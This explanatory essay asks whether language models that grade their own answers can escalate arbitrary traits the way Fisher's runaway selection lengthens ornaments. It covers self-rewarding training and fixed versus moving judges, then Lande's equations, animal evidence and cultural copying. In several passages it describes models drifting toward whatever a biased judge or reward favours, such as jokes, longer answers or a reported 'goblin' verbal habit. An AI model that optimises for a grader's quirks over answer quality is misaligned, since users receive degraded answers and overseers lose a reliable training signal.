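# Runaway selection and self-judging models: can a model that grades its own output escalate arbitrary traits?

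## What self-judging models are, and what runaway selection means

Runaway selection is an explanation from evolutionary biology for why some animals have ornaments that don't help them survive. Ronald Fisher sketched it in 1915 and set it out more fully in 1930. In his account, a trait (any measurable feature, such as the length of a peacock's tail) evolves together with a preference (a chooser's tendency to favour some values of the trait over others, such as a peahen's preference for longer tails). Growth in either one speeds up growth in the other, and the tail can end up far longer than selection for survival alone would produce.

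A self-judging model is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that grades its own answers. A developer can have it answer a question several times, have it score the answers, and train it on the result. The trained model writes differently and may also grade differently, and it then goes through the same process again.

In both runaway selection and self-judging models, the same system contains the preference and the trait it favours. A peahen's egg carries both genes for tails and genes for taste in tails, and a self-judging model writes and grades with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This raises the question of whether self-judging can escalate an arbitrary trait, as Fisher's runaway selection does. A trait is arbitrary if the chooser favours it for reasons unrelated to survival or to the quality of an answer.

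### Fisher's argument

Suppose that peacocks with slightly longer tails were once also slightly healthier, and that some hens happened to prefer longer tails. Those hens' sons were a little healthier than other hens' sons, so the preference spread along with the tails. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* (Bailey and Moore, 2012) quotes Fisher's 1915 guess that such a preference begins with "conspicuous points which readily attract attention" and spreads because those features come with a small survival advantage.

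Once enough hens prefer long tails, the health advantage is no longer necessary. A hen who picks a long-tailed mate will have long-tailed sons whom other hens pick, so she gains grandchildren even if the tail makes flying harder. Her daughters tend to inherit her preference, so tail length and preference increase together. Fisher argued that the speed of the process is proportional to the development already reached, which makes growth exponential, like compound interest. The process eventually stops, perhaps because long-tailed males die so often that their success with hens no longer makes up for it, or because so few males live to breed that the hens' preference makes little difference to who leaves offspring. Fisher expected the standstill to last much longer than the rapid growth before it.

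Fisher's runaway process needs variation (individuals differ), selection (some variants leave more descendants because of the difference) and inheritance (offspring resemble their parents). Without variation, a hen would meet only identical tails and have nothing to choose between. A correlation between carrying the genes for the ornament and carrying the genes for liking it is a less obvious requirement. It means that the two occur together more often than they would by chance.

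UC Santa Cruz's *Runaway Sexual Selection*, a teaching page, shows where that correlation comes from with a simple example. Half the females are choosy and mate only with ornamented males, while the other half mate at random. Half the males have the ornament. Ornamented males attract all the choosy females and half the others, so they get three times as many matings as plain males. Two thirds of the ornamented males' mates are choosy, compared with none of the plain males' mates. A chick that inherits the ornament from its father is therefore more likely than other chicks to inherit choosiness from its mother. When females in the next generation favour ornamented males, they spread choosiness along with the ornament.

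Biologists mostly think that the genetic link between a preference and an ornament comes from separate genes that are inherited together, and that single genes affecting both play a smaller part. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* explains that the senses and nerves that perceive an ornament usually have little in common with the ornament's structure. A self-judging model has no mating to bring separate genes together, and it writes and grades with the same weights, so any link between how it writes and how it grades has to come from those shared weights.

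In an imaginary species of songbird, males sometimes end their song with a flourish that doesn't help any bird find food. If a few hens are attracted to the flourish, and their daughters inherit the preference while their sons inherit the flourish, Fisher's argument predicts that flourishes will become longer and more common, and that hens will prefer them more strongly. Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick put the argument into equations in the 1980s.

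### One round of self-rewarding training

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) described the procedure that later work on self-judging often adapts. Before starting the self-judging loop, they trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on human-derived data, which consisted of 3,200 requests with good human answers and 1,630 examples of grading. They kept a grading example only if its ranking of the answers agreed with the human ranking.

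1. A separate model, which never changes, writes a new prompt (a user's request) in the manner of the human examples.
2. The model in training writes four answers to it. Some randomness goes into the writing, so the four differ. In this role the model is the *policy*.
3. The same model, now in the role of *judge*, reads each answer together with a judging prompt. The prompt tells it to add up to five points, for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity, to justify the total briefly and to finish with the score. Scores vary from one attempt to the next, so the judge grades every answer three times and the procedure takes the average.
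4. The answer with the highest score becomes the preferred answer and the one with the lowest score becomes the rejected answer. If the two scores are equal, the pair goes in the bin.
5. The model trains on the pairs, and the new model returns to the first step.

The fifth step, preference training, adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to give the preferred answer to each prompt and less likely to give the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues used the method from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains the model directly on such pairs and doesn't need reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a numerical reward).

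One pass through these steps is a round, which corresponds to a generation in runaway selection. After the preparatory training, Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds, the first on 3,964 pairs and the second on 6,942, which gave them three models to compare.

Suppose the model ends one answer in ten with a joke. About a third of all batches of four answers will then include at least one that does. The judging prompt doesn't mention jokes, but its last point goes to answers that are, among other things, "engaging". If the judge awards this point slightly more often to answers that end with a joke, closing jokes will appear more often among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones, and training will make them more common.

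The biological terms fit fairly well so far. Variation is the *spread* of the candidates, meaning how much the four answers differ in their joking. The judge's bias shows up as *agreement*, the correlation between its scores and the trait among the candidates. Selection is the sorting into preferred and rejected answers, and inheritance is the training. If all four answers end with a joke, or if the judge's scores don't depend on jokes, this process doesn't change the joke rate.

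The daughter who inherits her mother's preference has no obvious counterpart yet in self-judging models. The new model has practised writing answers with more jokes in them, but nobody has trained it to grade jokes more generously. It might do so anyway. Yuan and colleagues give some reason to take the possibility seriously, since they supplied no new grading examples after the preparatory stage and the model's grading still changed, improving in their tests. The average length of answers also more than doubled over their three models, and they say the known link between length and estimated quality needs study. However, a change in grading accuracy is different from a growing bonus for one useless feature.

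The loop is also not fully closed, because people wrote the five criteria and the examples that started it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many methods of this kind dispense with human preference labels but still rely on human prompts, human judging formats or a supervised start. Self-judging is still in use. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a small model that acted as its own judge performed nearly as well as it did with much larger outside judges.

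### Fixed judges and moving judges

The joke rate could rise as described so far even if the judge's preference for jokes never changed. The judge could be a frozen copy of the original model or another program altogether. *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) calls a frozen copy of the model from before training a *fixed judge*, and the current model, which changes with every update, a *moving judge*.

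Much of the work called self-judging uses a fixed judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts the procedure of Yuan and colleagues for one of its comparisons, with a frozen copy of the base model as the judge. In *RLSR* (2025), a model with seven billion parameters set itself integration problems, and a fixed copy of the model graded its solutions. The model improved and then levelled off. The paper attributes the plateau to the limits of the judge and proposes that future work improve the model and the judge together.

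The main argument for a judge that changes during training, which Yuan and colleagues had already made, is that a frozen judge limits what the policy can learn. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, uses a changing judge. Its critic is a copy of the policy's own weights and by default follows what the paper calls an online strategy. Training also keeps a separate reward for correct final answers alongside the critic's verdicts.

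Stranges and Yang hypothesize that a moving judge gives less steady feedback than a fixed one, because any improvement or deterioration in the writer also changes the judge. In their run, the training loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) fell by 0.0059 with the fixed judge and by 0.0033 with the moving one. That fits the hypothesis, but the loss measures how well the model fits its judge's rankings, so the judge's standards could drift a long way without affecting the loss.

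In Fisher's runaway process, the trait and the preference for it drive each other. Peahens whose taste never evolved could still select for longer tails, but the tails could not change their taste, so the process would not run away. The same is true of a model graded by a fixed judge. A moving judge makes this feedback possible but does not guarantee it, since the judge's weights can change in many ways that leave its bonus for jokes the same. The quantity that matters is the *coupling*, which is how far the preference moves when the trait moves. It is zero by construction for a fixed judge, but has to be measured for a moving one.

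### Runaway and lock-in

People sometimes call any habit that takes over a model's output a runaway. The term can refer to two quite different things, and an invented example with round numbers shows the difference.

Suppose first that the model knows three ways to end an answer: a joke, a summary, or a question to the user. Initially, 40 per cent of answers end with a joke, and the judge's bias doubles the odds of a joke in each round. After five rounds, 96 per cent of answers end with a joke. No answer contains anything the model wasn't producing at the start, and the process ends when the summaries and questions are gone. This is *lock-in*, in which one existing variant crowds out the others.

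In another example, the trait is the number of jokes in each answer. At the start, answers average half a joke and none has more than two. The judge gives 0.2 points for each additional joke, and each round raises the average number of jokes by the size of that bonus. With a fixed judge, the average rises by 0.2 every round. With a moving judge and a coupling of one half, the bonus also grows each round, by half the latest increase in the average.

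| Round | Lock-in: answers ending with a joke | Fixed judge: jokes per answer | Moving judge: jokes per answer | Moving judge: points per extra joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 57% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 84% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 91% | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 96% | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.52 |

The moving judge produces a *runaway*: the trait and the preference for it reinforce each other at a growing rate, and both move past their original range. By the fifth round the average answer has more jokes than any answer had at the start, and the bonus has grown more than sevenfold. On a five-point scale this could not go on for long, a limit similar to the checks Fisher described. The fixed judge would also carry the average past two jokes, in the eighth round, if the model kept producing answers with more jokes than the previous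 ones. So leaving the original range does not by itself establish a runaway. The two judges look exactly alike in the first round, and the last column shows the difference between them.

A changing preference doesn't guarantee runaway either. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that retrains on the outputs its users pick, while the users' tastes drift toward whatever the model typically produces. Trait and preference reinforce each other, but the model can only choose from a finite list of possible outputs, and the strength of the users' preference is capped. If one output starts with a large enough lead, both in its share of what the model produces and in the users' tastes, it ends up as the only one, which Wei and colleagues call "winner lock-in".

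Reports of real cases seldom show whether the scorer's bias toward a trait grew over time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one verbal habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. The company found that a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited. The habit spread to answers outside that personality, and the company found many mentions of the creatures in data it used to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this a feedback loop, and it is one, because rewarded outputs were reused as training data and reinforced the habit. But the scorer was a reward signal, and the company does not describe the model grading itself. It also reports how often the goblins appeared but not whether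 the reward's bias toward them grew from one model to the next, and a constant bias would explain those counts as well as a growing one.

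## The mathematics of Fisher's runaway, and the evidence in animals

Either a fixed or a growing preference could have lengthened the peacock's tail, so biologists face the same ambiguity. To separate the two, they need to know how much the preference changes when the tail changes, and how much it would have to change for a runaway to start. Fisher answered these questions only in words. Lande (1981), in *Models of speciation by sexual selection on polygenic traits*, supplied the equations, and Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, counted 20 later models built on the same framework.

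### Lande's equations

Lande considered a species in which males give their young nothing but genes and each female has many males to choose from. Every female finds a mate, and her taste affects neither her survival nor the number of her young. Many genes with small effects influence tail length, and many others influence preference. From one generation to the next, the averages then change as follows:

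Δz = ½ G β

Δy = ½ B β

- *z* is the average tail length of the males and *y* is the average preference of the females. Δ means the change over one generation.
- *β* is the total selection on tail length: how much a male's relative success in leaving offspring rises for each extra unit of tail, counting both survival and mating.
- *G* is the genetic variance in tail length, a measure of how much males differ in the tail genes they pass on.
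- *B* is the genetic covariance between tail length and preference, a measure of how far genes for long tails and genes for liking long tails occur in the same animals.

A breeder could measure B, the least familiar of these, by letting several hundred males each father many young and recording the average tail length of each male's sons and the average preference of his daughters. If each male is plotted as a point, with his sons' tail length on the horizontal axis and his daughters' preference on the vertical axis, the slope of the line fitted to the points is B/G. If the slope is 0.3, a male whose sons have tails one unit longer than average tends to have daughters whose preference is 0.3 units stronger than average.

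The factor of one half appears because only males have the tail, so selection on tails acts only on fathers, who supply half of each chick's genes. The second equation has no term for selection on preference. A peacock never uses his preference genes, but he passes them to his daughters. If long-tailed males father more chicks and also carry more genes for liking long tails, the average preference rises.

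What remains is β. In the simplest version it has two parts that pull against each other:

β = b y − c (z − θ)

Here *b* is the strength of mate choice, meaning how much each unit of average preference adds to the advantage of a longer tail. *θ* is the best tail length for survival, and *c* sets how fast the survival penalty grows as tails move away from *θ*. Bailey and Moore build their model on much the same balance between mate choice and survival.

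Evolution stops when β is zero, which happens when y = (c/b)(z − θ). This equation describes a line with slope c/b, which biologists call the line of equilibria. A population can stop evolving at any point on it, whether it has a weak preference and slightly long tails or a strong preference and very long tails.

Whether a population that is off the line moves back to it depends on how β changes:

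Δβ = b Δy − c Δz = ½ (bB − cG) β

So β changes by a constant percentage in every generation. If bB is smaller than cG, the percentage is negative, the imbalance dies away and the population settles on the line. If bB is larger, the imbalance grows exponentially, as Fisher claimed. The condition for a runaway is therefore

B/G > c/b

Each extra unit of tail length lowers survival by c. It also comes with B/G extra units of preference, each of which raises mating success by b. The process runs away if the gain in mating success exceeds the loss in survival, that is, if bB/G > c.

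B/G corresponds to the coupling in the joke example, where the judge's bonus changed half as much as the number of jokes. Jokes carried no penalty in that example, so c was zero and any positive coupling would have produced a runaway. When the trait reduces survival, the coupling must exceed a threshold to produce one.

### A worked example

In this example, G = 1, b = 0.2, c = 0.1 and θ = 0, so the threshold c/b is 0.5. Tails start at the best length for survival, z = 0, and females start with a mild preference for longer ones, y = 1. The initial β is 0.2. The table shows how this population evolves with three covariances.

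| Generation | B = 0: tail (preference stays at 1) | B = 0.3: tail | B = 0.3: preference | B = 0.8: tail | B = 0.8: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 60.7 | 49.6 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 1,228 | 983 |

With B = 0.3, the imbalance shrinks by 2 per cent a generation and the population settles at z = 5 and y = 2.5. With B = 0.8, the imbalance grows by 3 per cent a generation and the population never settles. After ten generations, the three populations are hard to tell apart by their tails, which are at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1. They are much easier to tell apart by their preferences, because one population's preference has not changed and another's has nearly doubled.

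An extravagant ornament is weak evidence for a runaway, because a population can evolve one and still come to rest. The population with B = 0.3 stops with tails two and a half times as long as a fixed preference would have produced. The amplification is larger just below the threshold. With B = 0.49 the population would come to rest at z = 100, but so slowly that an observer could easily mistake it for a runaway. Mead and Arnold call coming to rest in this way a "walk towards" the line, and they think it may be more common in nature than a runaway because it needs less extreme genetics.

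Lande stressed that the starting point matters as much as the genetics. If hens had begun with a mild dislike of long tails (y = −1), B = 0.8 would have caused a runaway towards ever shorter tails. If they had begun with no preference, nothing would have changed until something such as chance or the early survival advantage that Fisher proposed moved the population off the line.

Chance also moves settled populations, because selection returns them to the line but not to the same point on it. Two populations with identical genetics can therefore drift apart. Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009) simulated this and found that drift along the line can quickly produce populations that no longer mate with each other.

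Mark Kirkpatrick's 1982 model reached a line of equilibria in a different way. It has one gene with two versions for the ornament (present or absent) and another with two versions for the preference. *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory* (Kuijper, Pen and Weissing, 2012) describes its possible outcomes: the ornament vanishes, it spreads to every male, or the population stops at some mixture. Mead and Arnold point out that a model of this kind can't produce a runaway, because a male either has the ornament or doesn't, so the trait can't keep increasing. In the terms used for self-judging models, its extreme outcome is lock-in.

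### How choosy mating builds the covariance

The genes for an ornament and the genes for preferring it can be on different chromosomes. Reproduction separates them in every generation and choosy mating brings them back together, so the size of B depends on how successfully females mate with the males they prefer.

Kirkpatrick and Barton (1997), in *The strength of indirect selection on female mating preferences*, worked out how large the association should be. They expressed it as a genetic correlation, which is B rescaled to run from −1 to 1. It is roughly

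½ × (correlation between a female's preference and her mate's trait) × h(preference) × h(trait)

where each h is the square root of the heritability, the share of the differences between individuals that comes from genes they pass on. Suppose the heritability is 0.4 for tails and 0.2 for preference, and every female gets exactly the male she wants, so that the correlation between mates is 1. The genetic correlation is then 0.14. If the correlation between mates is a more modest 0.4, it drops to 0.06. Even with perfect choice and perfect heritability, the formula can't give more than 0.5.

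They next estimated how fast such an association can change a preference. They took a case in which the ornament signals a male's overall genetic quality, and multiplied the strengths of the links from preference to mate, from the mate's ornament to fitness, and from fitness to the next generation. They set two of the links to their maximum, used published estimates for the rest, and concluded that the preference would rarely change by more than 0.035 standard deviations per generation. They wrote that direct selection on other kinds of traits can produce changes more than ten times as large. If choosing lowers a female's own fitness even slightly, that direct loss may therefore outweigh the indirect gain.

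Their conclusion became the standard view, but Fry (2022) disputes it on two grounds in *A reexamination of theoretical arguments that indirect selection on mate preference*. He recalculated typical rates of evolution from the fossil and historical data that Kirkpatrick and Barton cited. The fastest average, for mammals that had recently colonised new places, was 0.015 standard deviations per generation, less than half the 0.035 that was supposed to be weak. For mammals since the last ice age it was 0.00015. He also objects to the idea that selection through a correlation must be weak because it passes through several links, since direct selection does too, although biologists don't write those links out.

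Fry's recalculation removes the evidence for a general rule, but it doesn't show that selection through the covariance is strong. The figure of 0.035 is an upper limit that assumes perfect links, and average rates of change in fossils can be slow even when selection was strong, if it kept changing direction. Fry accepts that Fisher's runaway is especially sensitive to the fitness lost in searching for a mate.

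*The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, by Derek Roff and Daphne Fairbairn, tests the formula by simulating 10,000 animals with 100 genes for the trait and 100 for the preference. The simulation let the genetic correlation evolve instead of fixing it. When a female could inspect at most five males, the correlation stayed at or below 0.2. With 20 males it reached 0.4, and with 100 it could approach 1 if females were very choosy and differed more in their preferences than males did in the trait. The formula underestimated the higher values, sometimes by half.

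The high correlations, however, depend on unrealistic assumptions about animals. In a survey of 20 species, Roff and Fairbairn found that females inspected 4.5 males on average, with a median of 2.9. In most of their simulations the correlation was below 0.2. If tails and preferences vary equally, a correlation of 0.2 means B/G = 0.2, well below the threshold in the worked example. A runaway would then require mate choice to be more than five times as strong as selection for survival.

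### Runaway without a genetic covariance

A low covariance rules out a runaway only if the trait affects the preference through genes alone. Bailey and Moore added a second route, a female's experience of the males she meets. In their model, her preference is the sum of what she inherited and ψ (psi) times the trait of those males. ψ can range from −1 to 1, and is positive if meeting showy males makes her choosier and negative if it makes her less choosy.

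The average preference now changes for two reasons. Daughters inherit preference genes from successful fathers, as before, and they also grow up among showier males. The second equation becomes

Δy = ½ (B + ψG) β

and the condition for a runaway becomes

B/G + ψ > c/b

ψ doesn't change where the trait's mating advantage balances its harm to survival, so the line of equilibria stays where it was. But ψ can change whether the population returns to that line. In the worked example, the population with B = 0.3 settled down. If ψ is 0.3, its coupling is 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5, and the imbalance grows by 1 per cent a generation. A population with B = 0 and ψ = 0.6 does the same. The population with B = 0.8 ran away, but would settle if ψ were −0.4.

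Exposure also helps explain how the runaway starts. Before females have any preference, longer tails bring no mating advantage, and there is no covariance between tail length and preference. If longer tails slightly improve survival, they spread anyway, and when ψ is positive, females who grow up among them come to prefer them. Fisher's guess about the origin of preferences needed a step like this.

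Bailey and Moore's main example is the field cricket *Teleogryllus oceanicus*. In some populations, a mutation called flatwing leaves males unable to sing, so a young female's surroundings are quieter where a larger share of males have it. Experiments have shown that the songs she hears change which mates she accepts. Measured values of ψ ranged from about −0.6 to 0.4 across isolated populations of this species, so the same mechanism may encourage a runaway in one place and damp it in another. When Bailey and Moore wrote, only three studies had estimated ψ for mate choice in any animal, so its usual size is unknown. Females can also copy each other's choices, which spreads a preference without changing any genes. A model's grading may shift in a similar way when it trains on its own answers.

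The tail length females prefer can rise with the trait even if they learn nothing from exposure. Roff and Fairbairn compared females that prefer a particular tail length with females that prefer a tail longer than the average of the males they inspect. Preference for a particular length never led to a runaway, but the relative preference always did when longer tails did not reduce survival. The trait moved 167 standard deviations from its starting point, while the genetic correlation between trait and preference stayed at or near zero. The relative preference itself shifted only about three standard deviations, so the length females preferred rose mainly because the average rose. The fixed judge in the joke example also had a constant preference for more.

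Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021), in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, found the same structure in contests between males, without female choice. In their model, a male judges his rival by a signal such as antlers and fights harder or backs off accordingly. Larger opponents are more dangerous, so a signal that makes rivals back off becomes more valuable as average body size increases. If large signals and large bodies go together genetically, selection for signals also increases body size, which raises the value of signals again. This runs away if the gain outweighs the signal's harm to survival, much as in Lande's condition. Moore and colleagues conclude that in all such runaways, the source of selection itself evolves.

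### What stops a runaway

The tail of more than a thousand units in the table is impossible, and it results partly from the straight-line survival penalty. If the penalty instead rises faster and faster as tails lengthen, the line of equilibria becomes a curve that steepens until its slope exceeds B/G. The population then settles at a large but finite ornament, much as Fisher expected.

Costs don't always rise soon enough to stop a runaway. In Roff and Fairbairn's simulations with relative preferences and a survival cost, no population ran away when females inspected at most five males, although Lande's condition predicted that some would. When females could inspect 20 or 100, every population ran away, far more than predicted. Roff and Fairbairn stopped these runs when male survival fell below 1 per cent, because the populations were heading for extinction.

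Choosing has costs too. A female who inspects several males spends time in view of predators, and if she is too fussy she may not mate at all. Let *k* be the strength of selection against preference and *H* the genetic variance in preference, so that selection now acts on both traits:

Δz = ½ (Gβ − Bky)

Δy = ½ (Bβ − Hky)

Unless the genetic correlation is perfect, both changes can be zero only if β and y are both zero, so the line of resting places shrinks to a single point, with no preference and tails at their best length for survival. In the worked example with B = 0.3 and H = 1, a cost of k = 0.002, a hundredth of the strength of mate choice, is enough to undo the ornament. Tails grow to about 4 by generation 125 and then shrink, eventually by half about every 280 generations. Kuijper and colleagues report that in the published models, too, the slightest cost of choosing makes costly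 preferences disappear.

With a cost of choosing, the condition for a runaway becomes bB > cG + kH. The population with B = 0.8 meets this condition until k reaches 0.06, which is thirty times the cost that erased the ornament in the stable population. In this model, small costs of choosing therefore remove moderate ornaments more easily than they stop extreme ones.

Two things can maintain ornaments in the stable case. Most mutations that affect a complicated ornament probably make it smaller, and in some species males with smaller ornaments keep arriving from elsewhere. Either way, the population always contains some plain males, and females continue to benefit from avoiding them.

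Selection also uses up the variation it works on. If all females choose the longest tails, the genes for short tails disappear, G shrinks and the response slows. Lande kept G and B constant, assuming that mutation replaces what selection removes. In Roff and Fairbairn's simulations, choosy mating reduced the heritability of the trait when females differed less in their preferences than males did in the trait, but raised it when females differed more, because some of them chose males at the extremes.

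Runaways can also reverse. Yoh Iwasa and Andrew Pomiankowski showed in 1995 that a trait and the preference for it can cycle forever if survival falls only slightly near the best length and steeply further out. The curve of equilibria is then flat in the middle, where the population is unstable, and steep at both ends, where it is stable. A population that leaves the middle runs away until it reaches a steep part of the curve. The preference gradually weakens there because choosing slightly lowers fitness, and the population slides back along the curve to the flat part. It then becomes unstable again and runs away in the other direction, towards reduced ornaments. Bailey and Moore found that a positive ψ widens these swings.

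Mead and Arnold report cycles in three families of models, so the cycles are less likely to be a quirk of one set of assumptions. They suggest that cycles might explain why closely related newts, jumping spiders and birds have such different ornaments. They think the best test would be to follow a population long enough to see whether its ornaments become more and then less exaggerated.

### Measured covariances

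The most direct way to measure B is to compare relatives of opposite sex, either fathers' ornaments with daughters' preferences or mothers' preferences with sons' ornaments. Another way is to breed animals for the male ornament alone and see whether female preference changes, as it should if the two are inherited together. Researchers have done this with an exaggerated male trait in stalk-eyed flies and male colour patterns in guppies. In 2004, Mead and Arnold listed studies of the covariance in fruit flies, stalk-eyed flies, crickets, guppies and sticklebacks. The stickleback study reported a positive genetic correlation between the male ornament and the females' preference for it.

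Other studies, cited by Bailey and Moore, found a lower covariance than expected or none in red jungle fowl, collared flycatchers and the fruit fly *Drosophila montana*. In the fruit fly, the males' song and the females' preferences both varied, but not together. Greenfield and colleagues (2014) statistically combined the published results in a meta-analysis, *The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection*. Its subtitle refers to the "rarity and overall weakness" of the genetic correlation between trait and preference, and its abstract ends with the idea that Fisher's mechanism works only intermittently.

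These low values may not count much against a runaway. They agree well with the simulations, in which correlations above 0.2 were unusual, and they are hard to measure. With 100 families, the standard error of a correlation close to zero is about 0.1, so a study of that size could easily miss a true correlation of 0.1. Biologists also can't estimate the genetic correlation by comparing females with the mates they chose, because Roff and Fairbairn found that the correlation between mates was always higher than the genetic correlation and was a poor guide to it.

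A weak covariance doesn't by itself rule out a runaway, because the condition compares B/G with c/b. A small B/G is enough where long tails reduce survival only slightly and mate choice is strong. To test the condition, researchers would need to measure the covariance, the ornament's effect on survival and the strength of mate choice in the same species. In 2004, Mead and Arnold knew of no measurements of how strongly selection acts directly on preferences, or of whether the genetic variances and covariances of ornaments and preferences stay stable as these traits evolve.

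### Good genes and sensory bias

A female's preference is easy to explain when males feed their young or defend good territories, because she gains by choosing a male who looks able to do so. The dispute is mainly about species whose males provide only genes.

According to the *good genes* hypothesis, an ornament signals the male's inherited health. A sickly male can't grow a fine tail, so females who choose fine tails have healthier young. The hypothesis predicts that attractive fathers have offspring that survive better, whereas Fisher's argument requires only that they have attractive sons. *Meta-analysis suggests choosy females get sexy sons more than "good genes"* pooled studies of both benefits. The results supported Fisher's version and were inconclusive about good genes, although attractive fathers tended to have offspring with better physiological traits, such as immune defences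 and bodily condition.

Fisher's process and good genes aren't really rival explanations, though the comparison is useful. Choosy mating creates a covariance between preference and ornament whatever the ornament signals, so Mead and Arnold regard Fisher's process as operating in the background of every good-genes case. They judge that good genes probably add little to it, for the reason Kirkpatrick and Barton gave. Fry argues that the amount depends on the species. Where a male can do little for his mate or her young, the genetic benefits of choosing him are likely to matter at least as much as anything else he provides.

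*Sensory bias* is the hypothesis that preferences are by-products of senses that evolved for other purposes, such as finding food or spotting predators. A female whose eyes evolved to notice ripe fruit may also notice red males, before redness carries any information about them. Computer simulations of simple nervous systems often develop preferences that were not selected for, such as a liking for symmetrical mates. Kuijper and colleagues cite these as evidence that preferences can arise with no benefit to the chooser, but add that the details of the nervous system strongly affect which biases appear.

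Fry sees a weakness in sensory bias as an explanation of why preferences last. If a taste for red helps females find fruit but leads them to poor mates, genes that affect only mate choice would gradually correct the mistake. Selection could hold this correction back while it is still changing the taste in fruit, but not once that taste reaches its best value. Sensory bias could still explain how preferences begin. Kuijper and colleagues note that Fisher's process can take over once a preference has gained a foothold for any reason, so the covariance could then strengthen it.

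Roff and Fairbairn think preference and ornament are unlikely to coevolve rapidly in wild populations. They think rapid coevolution is most likely in species that mate at leks, display grounds where many males gather and females come only to choose a mate. Fry also expects genetic benefits to matter most in these species. Peafowl are a traditional example, but the 11 peahens in Roff and Fairbairn's survey inspected only three males each on average, and none inspected more than five.

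## Runaway and conformity when preferences are copied

The genetic association that drives Fisher's process is weak in most animals, but people also pass on ornaments and tastes by copying each other. Copying can spread a trait and the taste for it together, within a single generation. Copying is also a closer comparison for a self-judging model, which learns from its own earlier answers.

### Copying a marker along with the taste for it

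A young fisherman who wants to learn from the best in his village can't easily compare everyone's catch over many years, so he may go by something easier to see, such as who has the finest boat. Boyd and Richerson (1985), in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, call this *indirect bias*. The learner chooses a person to copy, then adopts that person's habits. *Model 4*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, lists success, age and prestige as common reasons for choosing someone.

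Boyd and Richerson argued that the marker itself can run away. Suppose that fishermen paint stripes on their boats, and that at first the better fishermen paint more of them. Learners who look for striped boats find slightly better teachers, so the preference for stripes spreads. A learner who picks a teacher for his stripes copies his fishing methods, his stripes and his belief that stripes mark a good fisherman. Striped teachers eventually attract the most pupils, who copy both the stripes and the preference, so both can keep spreading even if stripes no longer have anything to do with fishing.

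A made-up example shows how a taste for striped boats can spread even though nobody chooses a teacher for his taste. A village has 100 teachers, of whom 20 have striped boats and 30 care about stripes. Caring about stripes is more common among teachers with striped boats (12 of 20) than among those with plain boats (18 of 80). Of 100 pupils, 30 learned at home to care about stripes, and they all choose teachers with striped boats. The other 70 choose at random, so 14 of them also get teachers with striped boats. If every pupil adopts his teacher's kind of boat and his teacher's opinion of stripes, 44 per cent of the pupils will have striped boats, compared with 20 per cent of the teachers, and 39 per cent will care about stripes, compared with 30 per cent. If the taste had been equally common among both groups of teachers, its share would have stayed at 30 per cent.

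The calculation is the same as in Lande's equations, with pupils in place of offspring. A runaway therefore still requires an association between preference and marker strong enough to outweigh any disadvantage of the marker, and a marker that can keep increasing, as the number of stripes can.

Copying can preserve the association better than mating does, because a pupil who copies one teacher in everything takes over the whole combination of boat and opinion. If he instead copies his boat from one person and his opinions from another, he breaks the combination up, much as reproduction does with genes.

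Runaway requires people to keep following a marker after it has stopped being informative, and there is some evidence that they don't. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), a review of experiments on cultural change, reports that participants follow prestige only when it reliably indicates success and they can't see success directly. This limit on runaway may be weaker in a village, where success is usually harder to judge than in a laboratory game with scores.

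### Learned preferences for mates

In Kevin Laland's 1994 model of sexual selection, females learned which males to prefer, while males inherited the trait genetically. A learned preference gives the preferred males more young, just as an inherited one does, so it can favour genes for a trait even if no genes for the preference exist.

Nakahashi (2017), in *Cultural sexual selection in monogamous human populations*, points out that earlier models with cultural traits or preferences assumed species in which one male can have many mates. In his model, everyone has at most one partner at a time. Each member of the choosy sex courts one member of the decorated sex, and decorated individuals whom nobody courts go without a partner that season. Everybody sees who succeeded and who failed. The choosers then form an ideal for the next season:

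ideal = b × (average trait of those with a partner) + (1 − b) × (average trait of those without)

Suppose the trait is the number of neck rings, and people with a partner wear 11 on average while people without one wear 5. With b = 0.5, the ideal is 8 rings. With b = 1, it is 11, so choosers simply copy the preferences of successful people. With b = 1.4, it is 13.4, more than people with partners wear on average, because choosers also want someone unlike the people without partners. Nakahashi describes b as the strength of the aversion to unpopular individuals. The decorated sex forms its own ideal in the same way, with its own weight.

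The only resting point in the model is a population that wears whatever is easiest to wear and prefers it. A population near this point always returns to it if both sexes form ideals between the overall average and the average of successful individuals, so ordinary imitation of success is not enough to start a runaway. But if the choosers' aversion is strong enough, traits and preferences move away from the resting point whatever the decorated sex copies. In Nakahashi's main illustration, with three choosers for every decorated individual, his condition puts the threshold at about b = 1.35. A very small b, which means that choosers seek out unpopular looks to avoid competition, can also destabilize the population, but the traits then swing back and forth between widening extremes.

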